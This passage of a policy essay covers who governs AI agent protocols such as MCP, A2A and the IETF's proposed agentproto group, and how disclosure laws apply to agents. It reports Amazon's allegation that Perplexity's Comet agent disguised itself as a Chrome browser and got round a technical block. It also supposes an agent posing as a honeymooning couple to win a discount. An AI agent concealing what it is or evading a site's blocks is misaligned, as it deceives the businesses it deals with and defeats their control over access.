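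| A2A (March 2026 rules) | Steering committee of eight companies | Anyone can contribute and attend | Persuade a majority of the committee |
| IETF | Working group, by rough consensus, then the IESG | Anyone | Appeal in stages, or petition to recall a leader |
| W3C | Working group, then the members | Members and invited experts; community groups are open | File a formal objection; members can force a vote |

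### Who proposes the IETF's agent work

Nine people signed the IETF request for the proposed agentproto group. Three work for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, China Mobile, Nokia and Five9, an American maker of call-centre software. Five of the nine work for companies headquartered in China, three for American companies and one for a Finnish company, although two of the three Huawei employees are based in Canada. None works for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

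The Agentic AI Foundation looks almost like the reverse. All eight platinum members are American, and the gold members, including Huawei and Alibaba, share a single seat. Companies with little influence over MCP have an obvious reason to prefer a forum where any engineer can speak. Some also have a commercial interest in the underlying network. Yao, Sarker and colleagues (2026) made an earlier case for this work in Shenzhen, in *Agent Communications Gap Analysis and Way Forward*, and one stated aim was to build the needs of mobile networks into the protocol's design.

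However, winning the argument at the IETF might not change what a host sends. The chairs told the July meeting that agentproto could coordinate with MCP and A2A but couldn't direct them. According to the IETF minutes, Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate those communities to rebuild on a new IETF layer when their protocols already work at scale. Someone from MCP had shown some goodwill, though, by suggesting a change to the draft charter.

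Civil society had little presence at that IETF meeting. The attendance list has 368 names, including 31 from Huawei, 18 from Cisco, 16 from China Mobile, two from Anthropic, two from the US National Security Agency and one from the European Commission. Consumers International sent one person, two came from the Internet Society and its Nigerian chapter, and four came from The IO Foundation, a digital rights non-profit. The draft minutes don't list any of these seven as speakers.

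Rights groups have long taken part in standards work. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) had joined the W3C by 1997 and went to its first IETF meeting in 2001. It has since helped publish a guide to the IETF for public interest advocates. But participants in a discussion reported by the Global Network Initiative said that the culture, complexity and cost of such bodies still disproportionately exclude civil society. A consumer group has to find a donor to fund months of mailing-list debate, which a network equipment company can treat as part of product development.

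Other organisations have considered or adopted possible remedies. The W3C has considered adding human rights to the reviews that each specification goes through, and setting up a free-to-join group to document threats and harms. The CNCF has a separate advisory board for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. A similar board for MCP could include a hotel chain, but it would have no obvious seat for the chain's guests.

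### Control of the text and control of the hosts

Embedding a safeguard in a standard gives power to the people who control the standard's text. If MCP's maintainers required a signed approval from a service on a trusted list, guests might be safer, but a small developer would need to use one of those services, and whoever kept the list could use it against competitors.

A neutral standard leaves the power to decide with the companies that control the hosts. If MCP requires nothing, TripHelper's maker decides whether to ask the guest, and can change that decision in any update without telling the hotel.

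The companies that shape agent standards are largely the same ones that make the hosts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have platinum seats and make popular hosts. Someone who distrusts them therefore gains less than it seems from moving a decision between the standard's text and the hosts.

The two options still differ for the guest. A rule in MCP is public and applies to every host that follows the standard, so a journalist or a court can compare a host's conduct with it. A host's own policy can be better or worse than its competitors', and a guest who dislikes it can switch hosts. Switching works fairly well for confirmation screens, which guests can see, but badly for disclosure, which mainly benefits the hotel.

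Moving the text to the IETF would give more people a say in it, though the same companies would still choose whether to implement the result. A wider say matters more when the groups affected have opposing interests, as they do over whether a hotel is entitled to know that an agent is calling. Most of those groups have no seat at the Agentic AI Foundation. Few people need a vote on how to fix a login flaw, so long as the fix works.

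### What law asks of an agent

An elected legislature has a better claim to settle such a dispute than two maintainers or a room of engineers. Governments also keep human rights obligations when they delegate work to national standards bodies, and the UN human rights office, OHCHR, listed these in a presentation at the IETF's July meeting. But existing disclosure laws mostly cover what a person reads or hears, not messages between programs.

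Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have given makers of existing systems more time to mark AI-generated content, but it didn't change the start date for this duty.

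If TripHelper phones or chats with a guesthouse's owner, TripHelper's maker has to ensure that the owner knows it is an AI. This doesn't require a protocol, because the agent can tell the owner. When TripHelper sends a tool call to a hotel's server, the duty probably doesn't apply, because no person is at the other end.

The difficult case in between is a tool call that includes a question about late arrival, which the hotel's software shows to a receptionist. The receptionist is reading something an AI wrote, but TripHelper can't tell whether a person or a program will handle the question, and MCP has no standard field that would prompt the hotel's software to label it as AI-written. TripHelper could say in every question that an AI wrote it, which would be clumsy but might satisfy the law.

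**California's bot law.** Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to communicate with a person online with the intent to mislead them about whether it is a bot. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that they are using a bot is not liable. The law defines "person" to include companies, so it could in principle protect a hotel as well as its receptionist.

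Whether an agent breaks this law depends heavily on intent, though. An agent that poses as a honeymooning couple to get a discount might break it, but one that sends an ordinary booking over MCP without mentioning what it is almost certainly doesn't. A sentence in the conversation is enough to comply, so complying doesn't require a protocol field either. A field that only software reads might not count, since the disclosure has to inform the person.

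**Amazon's suit against Perplexity.** Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California laws against unauthorised computer access. It alleged that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and got round a technical block within a day. Amazon wants such agents to identify themselves and respect a site's decision to exclude them. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

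In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold the same month. The order doesn't settle the case, which concerns access rather than a general duty to disclose. But if Amazon's argument succeeds, any site could require disclosure in its terms and then use the disclosure to refuse entry.

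Both companies have money at stake. An agent that compares prices and buys without its user seeing an advertisement threatens some existing business models, as Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the IETF's November meeting.

A ruling for Amazon would be easier to apply if websites had a reliable way to recognise agents. Browsers send a software name, but any program can copy it, and Web Bot Auth's signatures are still voluntary.

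The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its stated aims include trusted adoption of agents and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The initiative imposes no duties. Bucknall and colleagues list two outputs by October: a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and a request for comments on agent security, which the government had published in January, before the launch.

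The initiative could produce a way to identify agents. A slide published by the ITU already credits it with "Unique Agent Identifiers", but neither of those outputs is a specification for such identifiers. US officials also seem content to build on what companies have written. *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Digital Watch, 2026) describes a panel in India that month where White House and Commerce Department officials appeared with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and MCP featured as a universal standard.

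| Item | Does it need a technical hook? | Does one exist? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Not when an agent talks to a person directly; it would help when software relays the message | No standard field in MCP; A2A's card describes only the agent being called |
| California's bot law | No, a sentence to the person is enough | Not needed |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Yes, if sites are to recognise agents reliably | An unverified software name; Web Bot Auth, in draft |
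| NIST's initiative | No, since it imposes no duty, but it may help to create one | Not from the initiative so far |

### Should law lead?

People who want law to lead can cite two examples from California. The state's bot law took effect years before anyone had an agent protocol, and Global Privacy Control, unlike Do Not Track, is enforceable because a statute backs it. They can also argue that a legislature can hear from hotels, guests and AI companies, and that voters can replace its members.

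A law can demand what no protocol can express, though the opposing claim, taken literally, denies this. Governments required telephone companies to support wiretapping even though the IETF refused to design for it, and Cisco wrote its own method. A legislature could likewise order every host to tell every hotel that an agent is calling, and leave the companies to work out how.

The claim is more convincing as a point about enforcement. Without a shared format, a small hotel couldn't refuse calls that lacked a disclosure, so a regulator would have to inspect the hosts. The European Union has already had trouble with rules adopted before the standards were ready. In the same November 2025 proposal, the Commission sought to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late.

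Engineers designed the telephone system's signatures before Congress required large companies to use them. That order lets legislators see what a mechanism does before they require it, but they may also end up requiring whatever information it happens to carry. If the only available credential names the agent's user, a disclosure law could easily end up requiring agents to identify their users.

Flanagan's list of reasons for identifying agents helps explain how to avoid that. She thinks the strongest reason is to decide who is liable when something goes wrong, such as when an agent exceeds its user's budget. Others include security and better service. Each reason calls for different information, and some don't require anyone's identity. For example, a hotel that wants to set a lower request limit for agents needs to know only that the caller is an agent. A court deciding who pays for an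 unwanted room needs to know what authority the guest gave the agent and which company ran it, but only after a dispute begins.

Her main worry is that services could link an agent's activities across parts of its user's life. A request for a flight might reveal a medical condition, a budget, and a job interview the traveller hasn't mentioned to their employer. No airline needs all of that, but a badly drafted duty to disclose whom an agent acts for, and why, could lead the agent to send it all in one message.

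A legislature can prevent this by stating what a disclosure is for and who may see it, limits that a message format can't enforce. But a legislature can't conveniently specify the format itself, and its rules don't bind a foreign host that never deals with the country's residents. An optional field like `automated`, in the fictitious booking extension, would supply the format and let each country decide whether to require it.
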